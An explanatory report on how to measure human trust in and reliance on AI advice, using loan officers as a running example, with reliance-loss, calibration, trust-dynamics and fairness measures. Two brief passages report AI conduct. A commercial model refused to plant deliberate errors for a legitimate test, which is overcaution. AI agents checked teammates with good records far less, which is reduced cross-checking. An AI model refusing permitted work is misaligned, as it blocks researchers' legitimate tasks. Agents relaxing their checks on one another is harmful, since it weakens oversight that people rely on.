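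People without AI set a quite strict criterion, with a c of about 1.16. An AI's recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. A tool that let people explore the evidence but gave no recommendation did not significantly change it. Neither sensitivity (d′) nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would have missed that the recommendations changed which errors people made.

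What Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't necessarily harmful. People who start out very strict miss many real themes, and lowering their threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. Benk and Miller also report that expertise did not prevent the bias, but their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about such puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

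This kind of measure would show whether the AI makes loan officers more inclined to call an applicant a bad risk. The evaluator should state what counts as a hit, because an officer can be reluctant to follow the AI and still be inclined to refuse applicants.

### How much the team could have gained

Neither d′ nor c shows how much accuracy or money a team loses by using advice badly. If the officer and the AI were right equally often on every kind of file, it would make no difference whose answer she chose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss by comparing the team with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

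The framework needs four numbers, given here for the 200 files with the first interface. Every right answer counts the same, but a bank could score answers by profits and losses instead.

| Quantity | Meaning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | the better of always keeping one's own answer and always following the AI | 75% |
| Benchmark | the rational decision-maker's result | 90% |
| Constrained benchmark | the rational decision-maker's result if it must adopt advice as often as the person did | 78% |
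| Team | the person's final answers | 72% |

The benchmark is 90% because the officer and the AI were both wrong on 20 of the 200 files, and choosing between their answers can't fix those. In the constrained benchmark, the decision-maker can adopt the AI's advice in only 26 of the 80 disagreements, the same number as the officer did. The decision-maker adopts it on 26 files where the AI is right and keeps the officer's 30 right answers. With the 100 files that both got right, that makes 156 right answers.

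The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the gain available from combining the two, here 15 points. Guo and colleagues divide the team's shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of this gain:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ available gain = (90 − 78) ÷ 15 = 0.8

Discernment loss = (constrained benchmark − team) ÷ available gain = (78 − 72) ÷ 15 = 0.4

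The second part is called discrimination loss. The total of 1.2 exceeds the available gain because the team did worse than the AI alone. Most of the shortfall comes from adopting advice too rarely. In this framework, over-reliance means adopting advice in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would, and under-reliance means adopting it in a smaller share. The officer under-relied because she adopted advice in 32.5% of disagreements, while the rational decision-maker would have adopted it in 62.5%.

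Discernment loss can rise even when d′ stays the same. With the second interface, the officer's d′ is unchanged, but her reliance loss falls to 0.30 and her discernment loss rises to 0.73, because she switches more often and so has more chances to switch on the wrong files. An officer who ignored the AI would have no discernment loss. The measure shows how much a person could gain by choosing better when to switch while switching equally often, so it is a poor way to compare the judgment of people who differ in their willingness to follow advice.

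### Why the 90% benchmark is too generous

To reach 90%, the rational decision-maker would have to know who is right in every disagreement. Nobody could know this from a loan application, because some applicants who look safe will default and some who look risky will repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes the same objection to any count of "incorrect" switches that relies on outcomes. An officer who follows the AI on an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying has made a good decision, even if the applicant later defaults.

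The benchmark is so high because each file is unique. The rational decision-maker is supposed to learn from the data how often the AI is right on files like the one being judged, but the data contain only one exact match, the file itself, and its outcome is known. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the result as an upper bound.

The researchers also compute a lower bound on the benchmark. The k-means algorithm sorts similar cases into k groups, and the decision-maker must follow the same rule for cases in a group that it can't tell apart. Using more groups brings the bound closer to the true benchmark, but also makes it more likely to reflect chance patterns in the data. The researchers therefore pick k by checking how well choices made on one part of the data work on another.

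Suppose the only useful grouping of the bank's files is by employment. Of the 80 disagreements, 40 concern salaried applicants, and the AI is right in 32 of them. The other 40 concern self-employed applicants, and the AI is right in 18. The best rule is to follow the AI on salaried files and the officer on the rest, which gives 100 + 32 + 22 = 154 right answers, or 77%. A decision-maker who may switch only 26 times should use every switch on salaried files, and can expect to be right on 72.8% of all files.

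| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 77% |
| Constrained benchmark | 78% | 72.8% |
| Team | 72% | 72% |
| Lost by adopting too little advice | 12 points | 4.2 points |
| Lost by adopting the wrong advice | 6 points | 0.8 points |

The officer's main problem is the same in both columns, but the possible improvement is much smaller in the second column. The available gain also shrinks from 15 points to 2, so her reliance loss would be 2.1 times the gain. An evaluator should therefore report the losses both in points and as shares of the available gain, and give both bounds.

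### Three experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. They mainly used the upper bound, then repeated the analysis with the lower bound. In much of the data, people saw the AI's advice before giving any answer of their own, so the framework depends on an estimate of what they would have answered alone.

The first experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), supplied the hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues later used. Lai and Tan found that people did better when they got more information from the AI, and best when they saw its prediction along with its accuracy. The re-analysis shows that none of the groups did as well as the AI alone. Even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because people's own answers contained so little information. Such an experiment can test whether people learn to follow a better judge, but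 hardly whether a team can beat the AI.

The re-analysis also found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had a lower discernment loss than people who saw a heatmap of important words, but a similar reliance loss. This is surprising, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the AI gets wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people understand how the AI's predictions relate to the truth.

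In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results significantly. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The re-analysis confirms that people adopted advice more often than the benchmark would, but this did little harm. Under both bounds, nearly all the loss came from misjudging which advice to adopt. These people therefore needed help telling which answers to doubt, and making them more sceptical in general would have achieved little.

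Fogliato and colleagues (2021) ran the third experiment, in which people predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, and others answered before seeing it and then revised. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the re-analysis, people who answered first adopted advice at a rate closer to the ideal, but their discernment loss was slightly higher. The appendix, which repeats the analysis with the lower bound, seems to report the opposite difference in reliance loss, so this result is uncertain.

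Guo and colleagues also conclude that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers in this experiment. The scoring may explain much of the difference. Both kinds of answer scored 1 minus the squared error, so someone who said 50% every time would score 0.75. Someone giving yes-or-no answers would have to be right 75% of the time to match that, and the AI was right on only 67% of the cases that Berger and colleagues took from the experiment.

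### Evidence counted twice

A high discernment loss shows that people adopt the wrong advice, but not why. One possible reason is that they don't notice how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Suppose an applicant has very low debts. The officer leans towards approval because of this, and then the AI recommends approval, largely for the same reason. If she treats the recommendation as an independent reason to approve, she counts the same fact twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

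*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that a person who combines an AI's advice badly with her own knowledge can be less accurate than she would be without the AI, even if the advice is informative. The advice helps only if the gain from its new information exceeds the loss from combining it badly. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examines whether the person's and the AI's decisions each contain information that the other hasn't used.

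In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers present a model that separates this error from a general tendency to give the AI too much or too little weight. It represents evidence as a number that is positive if it favours one answer, negative if it favours the other, and larger the stronger it is. A person who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

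own evidence + β × AI's evidence

If β is 1, she takes the AI's evidence at face value, and if it is below 1, she discounts it. Kong and colleagues call β trust, but they infer it from people's decisions, not from what people say, so in this report's terms it is closer to willingness. A second number, from 0 to 1, describes how much she is aware of the overlap and corrects for it.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she ignores this overlap completely, a weak AI can make her less accurate whenever λ is above 1 − β ÷ 2, which is one half when β = 1. For example, an officer might be right 75% of the time alone and get advice from an AI that is right about two-thirds of the time and shares 90% of its evidence with her. With that advice she would be right about 74% of the time, so the bank would have paid for a system that made its officers slightly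 less accurate.

An officer can protect herself by discounting the AI's evidence. With β = 0.5, the AI can harm her only if the overlap is above 75%. But a low β also means that she loses more of the useful information a good AI could provide. The best weight therefore depends on the system, and training all officers to take its evidence at face value could do harm if the system mostly repeats what they already know.

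Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
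| Estimated overlap | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Change in accuracy with a simulated rule for following advice | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

People working alone were right 61% of the time, so both models helped them a great deal. The estimated β was only 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. There was so little overlap that Kong and colleagues can't tell how far people corrected for it, though they can rule out that people ignored it completely.

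Participants followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, so the low β probably doesn't mean that they mostly ignored the AI. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often each model answered a question correctly over up to 50 attempts, a figure that participants never saw. Someone who often followed the AI but couldn't tell which questions were easy or hard for it would also seem to give this evidence little weight. β may therefore partly measure discernment, although the two are separate in the researchers' model.

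The simulated rule in the last row of the table chose between the person's answer and the AI's using only the person's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question. It did better than people with GPT-4o, where it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, but worse than people with Llama. The Llama result is apparently because people, unlike the rule, could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. This is evidence that people had some useful discernment with the weaker model, and that a rule to follow advice more often would have made no use of it.

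### Deciding who should decide

A bank could also avoid the problem of advice by having the AI decide some files and officers decide the rest. The bank then has to predict whether the AI or an officer will do better on each file. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves how accurate these predictions have to be.

Calibration in this sense depends on how the cases are grouped. A prediction is calibrated if it equals the true average within each group. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of files of every kind. An officer is right on 90% of files from local businesses and 60% of the others, and each kind makes up half of the total. A delegation system that predicts she will be right 75% of the time is calibrated for all files as a single group. But because 75% is below 80%, it sends every file to the AI, and the bank gets 80% of its decisions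 right. A system that is calibrated for each kind of file sends those from local businesses to the officer and the others to the AI, and the bank gets 85% right.

Their theorem shows that, leaving ties aside, a calibrated delegation system makes the fewest possible errors if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. The system needs to determine only whether the officer is better than the AI on each file, not exactly how good she is. But the more specialised her knowledge is, the finer the groups have to be. A system with enough information to track her strengths in every detail might also have enough to decide the files without her.

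The system usually can't achieve the best division of files if the officer has information that isn't in them. Suppose she is right on 95% of files when she has met the applicant and on 55% when she hasn't, and the files don't record which applicants she has met. If she has met half of them, the system can predict only her average of 75%, which is below the AI's 80%, so it again sends everything to the AI. If the files recorded the meetings, the system could send her the applicants she has met and reach 87.5% overall. More data of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, but the bank could close it by recording the meetings or by letting the officer claim files herself.

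## Measuring trust over time, in larger teams and in open-ended work

RAIR, RSR and d′ all apply when a person accepts or rejects one piece of advice from one system. But in the bank's daily work, the system's reliability can change, several AI agents may work on the same application, and one of them may draft a credit memo in which most statements are right and a few are wrong.

### Trust curves

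An evaluator has to measure trust more than once to see how it changes. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) found that none of the trust scales it reviewed treated trust as a process, and recommended repeating some questions after individual trials. Plotting the answers in order produces a trust curve.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) breaks the curve into steps. Participants did 40 recognition tasks with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rated their trust after each one. The measure is

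Trust adjustment = trust after this trial − trust after the previous trial

This gives 39 adjustments per person. The evaluator can average them separately for each of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers, for example to see how far trust falls when an officer abandons a right answer because of wrong advice.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust in a robot during two construction tasks. In each task, the robot succeeded, then failed, and then apologised with a sad face.

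| Average trust | Delivering materials | Gathering information |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

The last row divides the rise after the apology by the fall after the failure. For the first task, this is (65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 44%. But average trust was 65.3 before participants worked with the robot, so compared with that starting point, trust had recovered completely. An evaluator who reports a recovery should say what level counts as full recovery.

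To show that the apology caused the rise, an evaluator would also need a group whose robot failed and didn't apologise. An apology doesn't make a robot more reliable, so people who trust it more afterwards may be less well calibrated than before. A trust curve is most useful when people state their trust as a probability and the evaluator plots the system's reliability on the same chart.

### How far trust should move

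The National Academies report that failures affect trust more than successes do. This can be quite reasonable. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard rule for how a rational person would learn from experience:

Belief = (S × p₀ + right answers) ÷ (S + right answers + wrong answers)

Here p₀ is the person's first estimate of how often the AI is right, and S is how many observations that estimate counts as. Suppose an officer starts at 80% and S is 10. One right answer should raise her belief to 9 ÷ 11 = 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 8 ÷ 11 = 73%. Her trust should fall more after a wrong answer (7 points) than it rises after a right one (2 points), because a failure is more surprising when the system is usually right.

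Biswas and colleagues compared this rule with the ratings of 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their ratings moved about half as far as the rule implied (a slope of 0.49).

67% of the ratings did not change at all, which suggests that people were not simply learning slowly from each result. Among the ratings that did change, the slope was 0.95, close to the rule, but this figure is hard to interpret because it leaves out every trial on which people did not respond.

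A person's belief may change even when her rating doesn't, because she rounds to the nearest ten or is too bored to keep moving the slider. But people whose ratings never changed ended up worse calibrated. Their ratings stayed an average of about 30 points from the AI's real accuracy, while everyone else's average distance fell from about 31 points to 21. An evaluator should report the share of unchanged ratings next to the average change, and could ask for a rating only after every fifth or tenth file to make the question less tedious.

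An average trust curve can also fail to match any one person's trust. The National Academies note that when highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters. If trust stays at 80% for half the officers and drops to 20% for the other half, the average is 50%, although no officer's trust is near that level.

### The lag after a change in reliability

If the bank's system suddenly gets worse because a recession has changed who applies for loans, the officers may keep following it for a while. An evaluator can measure this lag by changing the AI's reliability at a known point in the experiment.

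Liu re-analysed a chess experiment in which an AI adviser's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. Participants' final answers were right 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Their first answers, given before they saw the advice, showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice caused most of the fall in final accuracy.

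Liu divides each later figure by the earlier one and averages the results:

Share of performance preserved = (20.8 ÷ 69.6 + 32.8 ÷ 69.6) ÷ 2 = 38.5%

If performance rises above its earlier level, the ratio counts as 1. He also counts how many people get back to 90% of their earlier performance. Of the 48 people he could score, 4 did so in the last five trials.

This standard is hard to meet because the earlier performance included help from a good AI. An officer who is right 65% of the time alone and 72% of the time with a good system would score only 90% (65 ÷ 72) if the system broke down and she immediately stopped following it. Accuracy without the AI is a fairer baseline for judging whether she reacted well.

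Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of the lag. It is more direct to compute, for each block of ten files, how often officers adopt the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Suppose they adopt it 60% of the time before the change, and a comparison group that has always had the bad system adopts it 20% of the time. The lag could then be defined as the number of files until the rate falls halfway, to 40%. If the rates in the four blocks after the change are 58%, 50%, 38% and 30%, the lag is between 20 and 30 files.

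Even a rational officer would need some time to lower her trust. Suppose she starts from the same 80% estimate, worth ten observations, and then sees 16 right answers in 20 files. If the system is right only 20% of the time from then on, the rule above takes another 30 files on average to bring her belief down to 50%. The chess players had only ten. The rule is slow because it assumes that the AI's reliability never changes, so an evaluator should say whether participants had any reason to expect a change. Those who did should give more weight to recent results.

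### Lost reward as a calibration distance

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure calibration by how much reward a team loses, and use a learning algorithm to suggest whose opinion to trust. A contextual bandit repeatedly chooses among several options, gets a reward for its choice, and learns which options pay best in which circumstances. It works in four steps:

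1. For each case, the bandit receives the facts, each member's opinion and the answer the team is about to give.
2. It estimates the reward for every possible answer from earlier cases and picks the most promising one. One version, LinUCB, estimates each reward as a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a bonus for answers it knows little about, so that it also explores.
3. It compares its pick with each member's opinion. An opinion that matches gets the label "trust", and one that differs gets the label "distrust".
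4. It receives the reward and updates its estimates.

The measure of calibration itself doesn't require the bandit:

Calibration distance = highest possible total reward − reward the team earned

If each right decision earns one point, the loan officer who got 144 of 200 files right has a distance of 200 − 144 = 56. An evaluator can compute the distance for successive blocks of files to see whether the team is losing more or fewer points over time.

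The distance depends on how well each member performs, although Henrique and Santos say it doesn't. With one point per right answer, the distance is the number of wrong decisions. Of these 56 wrong decisions, 20 were on files that the officer and the AI both got wrong, so only the other 36 depended on whom the officer trusted.

The researchers tested the bandit on records from three earlier studies. In the first, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In the second, participants estimated the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their release. In the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from videos. The table shows one group from each of the first two studies and all the data from the third.

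| | Speed dating | Defendants | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per decision | 1 if right | 100 minus the error in percentage points | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| Highest possible total | 2,400 | 1,100,000 | 8,619 |
| AI alone | 1,680 | 663,560 | 6,303 |
| Team | 1,537 | 635,340 | 5,979 |
| Best bandit | 2,263 | 744,700 | 7,858 |
| Team's calibration distance | 863 | 464,660 | 2,640 |
| Best bandit's distance | 137 | 355,300 | 761 |

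The distances are in different units, so we can't use them to tell which team was better calibrated. Within each dataset, the best bandit earned more than both the team and the AI. However, the best of the three algorithms was different in each dataset, and the one that did best on defendants was right on only 40% of the speed-dating trials. A bank would have to choose its algorithm before knowing which one would do best.

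The bandit may also have learned the answers to repeated cases. The endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses from 504 videos, so each video appeared about 17 times on average. An algorithm that can recognise a repeated case from its inputs can learn the right answer without learning whom to trust. In the speed-dating study, the AI was right on exactly 70% of trials in each of three groups, which suggests that many people judged the same few profiles. Such repetition could explain how LinUCB reached 94%.

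The bandit can also pick an answer that neither the person nor the AI gave. Its results therefore show how well a third predictor could do, which may be much better than people could do by choosing more wisely between their own answer and the AI's. In these tests, nobody saw the bandit's suggestions while making a decision, so it is unclear whether people would follow them. The method also assumes that rewards arrive immediately, but a bank waits years to find out whether a customer repays.

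### Teams with several people and agents

When one officer works with one system, the evaluator measures only that officer's trust in the system. If Ana and Ben work with three AI agents, each officer can trust each agent, the other officer and the team as a whole to a different degree, so the evaluator needs ten ratings. The National Academies warn that studies of pairs can't show how trust spreads through a larger team, for example by reputation.

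Ficke, Addis and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task*, designed an hour-long search-and-rescue exercise to measure trust at all these levels. One person works with two subteams, each with a drone and a ground vehicle. Every ten minutes, the participant rates from 1 to 5 how much they trust each agent and the whole team to perform as expected from then on. The participant also completes an eight-statement questionnaire before, halfway through and after the exercise. At about 10, 30 or 50 minutes, an agent makes a serious mistake, such as missing a bomb.

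Between ratings, the researchers record how often the participant accepts an agent's request for help, opens the menu with the agent's performance statistics, or nudges it to work faster or more carefully. They also record heart activity, skin conductance and speech, and can search the speech for keywords.

Each of these signs can have several meanings. Ficke and colleagues treat a quick response to an agent's message as a sign of low trust, because a worried person is more alert. But someone who values the agent may also answer quickly, so the researchers plan to check whether the behaviour correlates with the questionnaire. Their paper describes the method but does not report results.

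### When distrust spreads

A mistake by one agent can lower trust in the others. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) distinguishes component-specific trust from system-wide trust. A driver whose cruise control fails may lose trust only in the cruise control, or in the car's other automated functions as well.

de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues on this. About 160 people supervised four drones whose software identified targets, and could look at each image before they accepted the software's judgment. For half of them, all four drones were always right. For the other half, one drone was right only 70% of the time. Some people in each half received information about how well the drones performed.

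Without this information, people trusted the faulty drone about as much as the others. With it, they trusted the faulty drone much less and checked it more, which is good calibration. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than informed people whose drones were all perfect.

The published statistical test covers all four drones at once, and the faulty drone alone could make it significant. It is clearer to leave that drone out and compute

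Spillover = trust in the sound agents when all agents are sound − trust in the same agents when another one is faulty

If officers' trust in three sound agents is 85% when the fourth agent is also sound and 77% when the fourth is faulty, the spillover is 8 percentage points.

Spillover can be reasonable if all of the bank's agents run on the same language model, because an error by one is then some evidence about the others. Spillover is harder to justify in the studies that *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes, where people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

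A person's errors may have less effect on trust in their teammates or the team as a whole. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 people separately rated a technician, the AI that supported the technician, and the team. The technician's errors lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or the team. A small effect on trust in the team is still possible, but an evaluator who asked only about the team could have missed the loss of trust in the technician.

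Trust can also change without direct experience. Ana may start to doubt an agent because Ben complains about it. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model that its developers tested with 15 pairs of people, includes both a person's own experience with a robot and what they learn from a teammate. To separate the two, an evaluator has to record what the officers tell each other.

### When an output is partly right

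Suppose an AI drafts a credit memo with 20 factual statements about an applicant, and each statement has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, only about 36% of the memos (0.95²⁰) will contain no error. An officer who says she trusts the AI "90%" is undertrusting it if she means a single statement and overtrusting it if she means a whole memo, so the evaluator has to tell her which one the question is about.

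Neither figure measures how serious the errors are, and the first does not account for anything the memo leaves out. Every statement in a memo can be correct even if the memo omits the applicant's bankruptcy, so the evaluator should also list the facts a good memo must contain and count how many are missing.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a marking scheme for open-ended work. Each task has a few objectives, and the work meets an objective only if all the required evidence is present. A serious error limits the overall result, however good the rest of the work is. An error counts as serious only if the marker can point to it, it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it.

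All-or-nothing marking is close to how a bank would treat a memo with the wrong income figure. But it gives an officer who missed one required fact the same result as an officer who missed five, so an evaluator who wants to track improvement should also report the statement-level counts.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all. If an agent sends a refusal letter before the officer has made her decision, that is an error even if the letter is polite and accurate.

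### Measuring how well people check

When an officer edits a draft rather than accepting or rejecting it whole, an evaluator can measure how well she checks it by planting errors and recording what she changes. Suppose two officers each review ten memos of 20 statements. Of the 200 statements each officer reviews, 20 are planted errors and the other 180 are true.

| | First officer | Second officer |
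|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| True statements wrongly changed | 9 of 180 (5%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |
| Errors left in the final memos | 6 + 9 = 15 | 2 + 36 = 38 |
| Time per memo | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

The second officer catches more errors but adds so many of her own that her memos are worse than the drafts. Her discernment (d′) is about 2.1 and the first officer's is about 2.2, so they are almost equally good at telling true statements from false ones, but the second officer is more suspicious. Peh and colleagues recommend placing true but surprising statements next to the errors, because a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion.

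The evaluator should check the drafts for errors nobody planted, because otherwise an officer's correction of a real mistake will count as a false alarm.

The time an officer spends reviewing a memo helps to explain a poor result. An officer who catches few errors in one minute probably didn't read the memo, while one who catches few in ten minutes may not know what to look for. But speed shouldn't earn points because, as Peh and colleagues note, a person who sends the AI's work unread will always be the fastest.

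The amount of checking can also measure reliance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies this to teams of AI agents by measuring how much less an agent checks a teammate with a good record than the same model does without any memory of that record. The more capable models checked 60% to 85% less. After a failure, agents were slow to reduce their checking again, and failures close together had a longer-lasting effect than the same number spread out.

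The same calculation would work for people. If an officer verifies 80% of the statements from a new agent and 30% of those from one she has used for months, her checking has fallen by (80 − 30) ÷ 80 = 62.5%. The evaluator has to compare this with the errors the officer catches, because checking less is sensible only if the agent is reliable or she checks the right statements.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measures reliance on the tool as a whole by having people bid to use it. The study compares tools that fail on easy tasks with tools that fail on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, this difference mattered mostly to people who rarely consumed AI-related content. Bids measure how much people want the tool, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

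### When the AI can pass the test by itself

If officers may use an AI during a test of their checking, a good result may belong to the AI. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, call this the AI floor: the success rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort or skill, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply. If people who lack the skill fall back on this strategy, then

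Pass rate = floor + (1 − floor) × share of people with the skill

If a test has a floor of 50%, so that unskilled officers pass half the time, and the 40% of officers who are skilled always pass, 70% of all officers will pass. Such a test would need three times as many tasks to measure people of middling ability as precisely as a test with no floor.

Evaluators can estimate the floor in advance by running the AI alone, but they need many runs. If the AI fails in all of five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. It takes 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%.

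Peh and colleagues made about 700 such runs in October 2026 with a current commercial model. When given the source documents and a draft with errors, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs that tested this. An evaluator who gives officers the same materials and lets them use an AI would therefore learn little about how well the officers themselves check a draft. The researchers use separate code to plant errors in the AI's draft, because the model refused to state falsehoods when instructed to.

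Testing only simple copying also gave a poor estimate of the floor. Of the 16 tasks the researchers first designed, ten seemed safe when the AI got the whole task at once. Only three of those ten still seemed safe in every condition when the simulated candidate used other shortcuts, such as pasting the task in pieces. The researchers later applied their marking scheme to 155 runs of plain copying. Only one run reached the passing standard, though 85 reached the basic level below it.

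All of this evidence comes from simulated candidates, and an AI assistant marked the 700 runs. The simulated careless candidates were unrealistic because the AI playing them mostly acted carefully. The results show that a test can keep an AI from passing alone, but they don't yet show that it ranks real people correctly.

In the proposed test, candidates also answer questions about their work after submitting it, with the AI switched off. An answer counts as right if it accurately describes the work, even if the work is wrong, so the evaluator can separate people who made a mistake from people who don't know what they submitted. Peh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

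## Choosing and computing a fairness measure for the team

An audit of the loan system's recommendations cannot show whether the bank's final decisions are fair, because officers may override the system differently for different groups of applicants. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that even biased recommendations do not necessarily make decisions less fair than they were without the system.

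### From the AI's gap to the team's gap

Consider only the qualified applicants in one group, meaning those who would repay. The share of them that the team approves is

Team approval = AI approval × (1 − share of approvals overturned) + AI rejection × share of rejections overturned

Suppose the AI approves 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 70% in group B. Officers overturn 10% of its approvals in each group, but they overturn 50% of its rejections in group A and 20% in group B.

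Group A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 82%

Group B: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%

The gap grew from 10 points for the AI alone to 13 for the team. If officers had also overturned half of the rejections in group B, the team would have approved 78% of that group's qualified applicants, and the gap would have been 4 points.

When officers override at the same rates in both groups, the team's gap is the AI's gap multiplied by (1 − share of approvals overturned − share of rejections overturned), here 10 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.5) = 4 percentage points. Equal override rates therefore never widen the AI's gap, but they can narrow it while making both groups worse off. For example, officers who overturned half of all recommendations at random would close the gap by approving only 50% of qualified applicants in each group. An evaluator should therefore report both groups' approval rates along with the gap.

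Unequal overriding accounts for 9 or 6 points of the 13-point gap, depending on which group's override rates are used as the baseline. If the team used group A's rates for everyone, the gap would be 4 points, so unequal overriding adds 9. If it used group B's rates for everyone, it would approve 76% of one group and 69% of the other, a gap of 7 points, so unequal overriding adds 6. Giving both figures is safest.

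The formula uses qualified applicants because override rates over all applicants are hard to interpret. Officers who overturned only the AI's mistakes would still override more often for the group where the AI makes more mistakes. Among qualified applicants, every rejection is a mistake, so a difference in how often officers correct rejections means one group gets less help. The same formula, applied to applicants who would default, gives the team's false positive rate.

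### When overrides cannot widen the gap

The bank may also want to know whether using the AI made its decisions fairer. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) compares the team's gap with the gap people would have without AI.

Suppose officers alone approve 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 60% in group B. A new AI that approves 90% in both groups is fair by itself. But if officers adopt its recommendations only for group A, they approve 90% and 60%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. An AI that approves 70% in both groups is safer, because the gap stays at 20 points if officers ignore it, falls to 10 if they adopt its recommendations for one group, and disappears if they adopt them for both.

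Ge and colleagues prove that no pattern of adoption can widen the gap if and only if three conditions hold:

- The AI's own gap is no larger than the officers' gap without it.
- For every kind of applicant, the AI is at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group as the officers are.
- For every kind of applicant, the AI is no more favourable to the advantaged group than the officers are.

It is not enough for the last two conditions to hold on average. If the AI rejected one kind of group B applicant that officers used to approve, officers could widen the gap by following only those rejections.

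This protection can have drawbacks. The AI that approves 70% in both groups would refuse some qualified applicants in group A whom officers now approve. Ge and colleagues show that in some situations no AI can be at once fair by itself, safe under every pattern of adoption, and at least as accurate as people alone. If people's decisions have no gap between groups, the only safe AI is one that copies them.

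A simulation used criminal sentencing records from Virginia to test three kinds of tool. With the most accurate tool, 54% of judges made less fair decisions than they would have alone. With the most accurate tool that was fair by itself, 14% did. With a tool designed not to reduce fairness under any pattern of adoption, 2 of 170 judges became less fair, and only slightly. The simulation assumes that judges would override the new tools in the same way they overrode their existing one. This is doubtful for a tool that gives very different advice, so the 54% and 14% are rough estimates.

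### Good calibration and good reliance can leave a gap

Trust can also match reliability overall but not within either group. Suppose half the files come from each group, and an officer believes the AI is right 85% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B | All files |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Officer's belief | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Belief minus reliability | −10 points | +10 points | 0 |

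This officer's trust is calibrated on average but miscalibrated on every file, like that of Ana, who trusted the system equally on salaried and self-employed files. The officer will probably reject too much good advice about A and accept too much bad advice about B.

The mismatch is worse for a small group. If only 10% of the files came from group B, the AI would be right 93% of the time overall. An officer who believed that figure would underestimate the AI's accuracy by 2 points for group A and overestimate it by 18 points for group B. An evaluator should therefore compute the average gap separately for each group.

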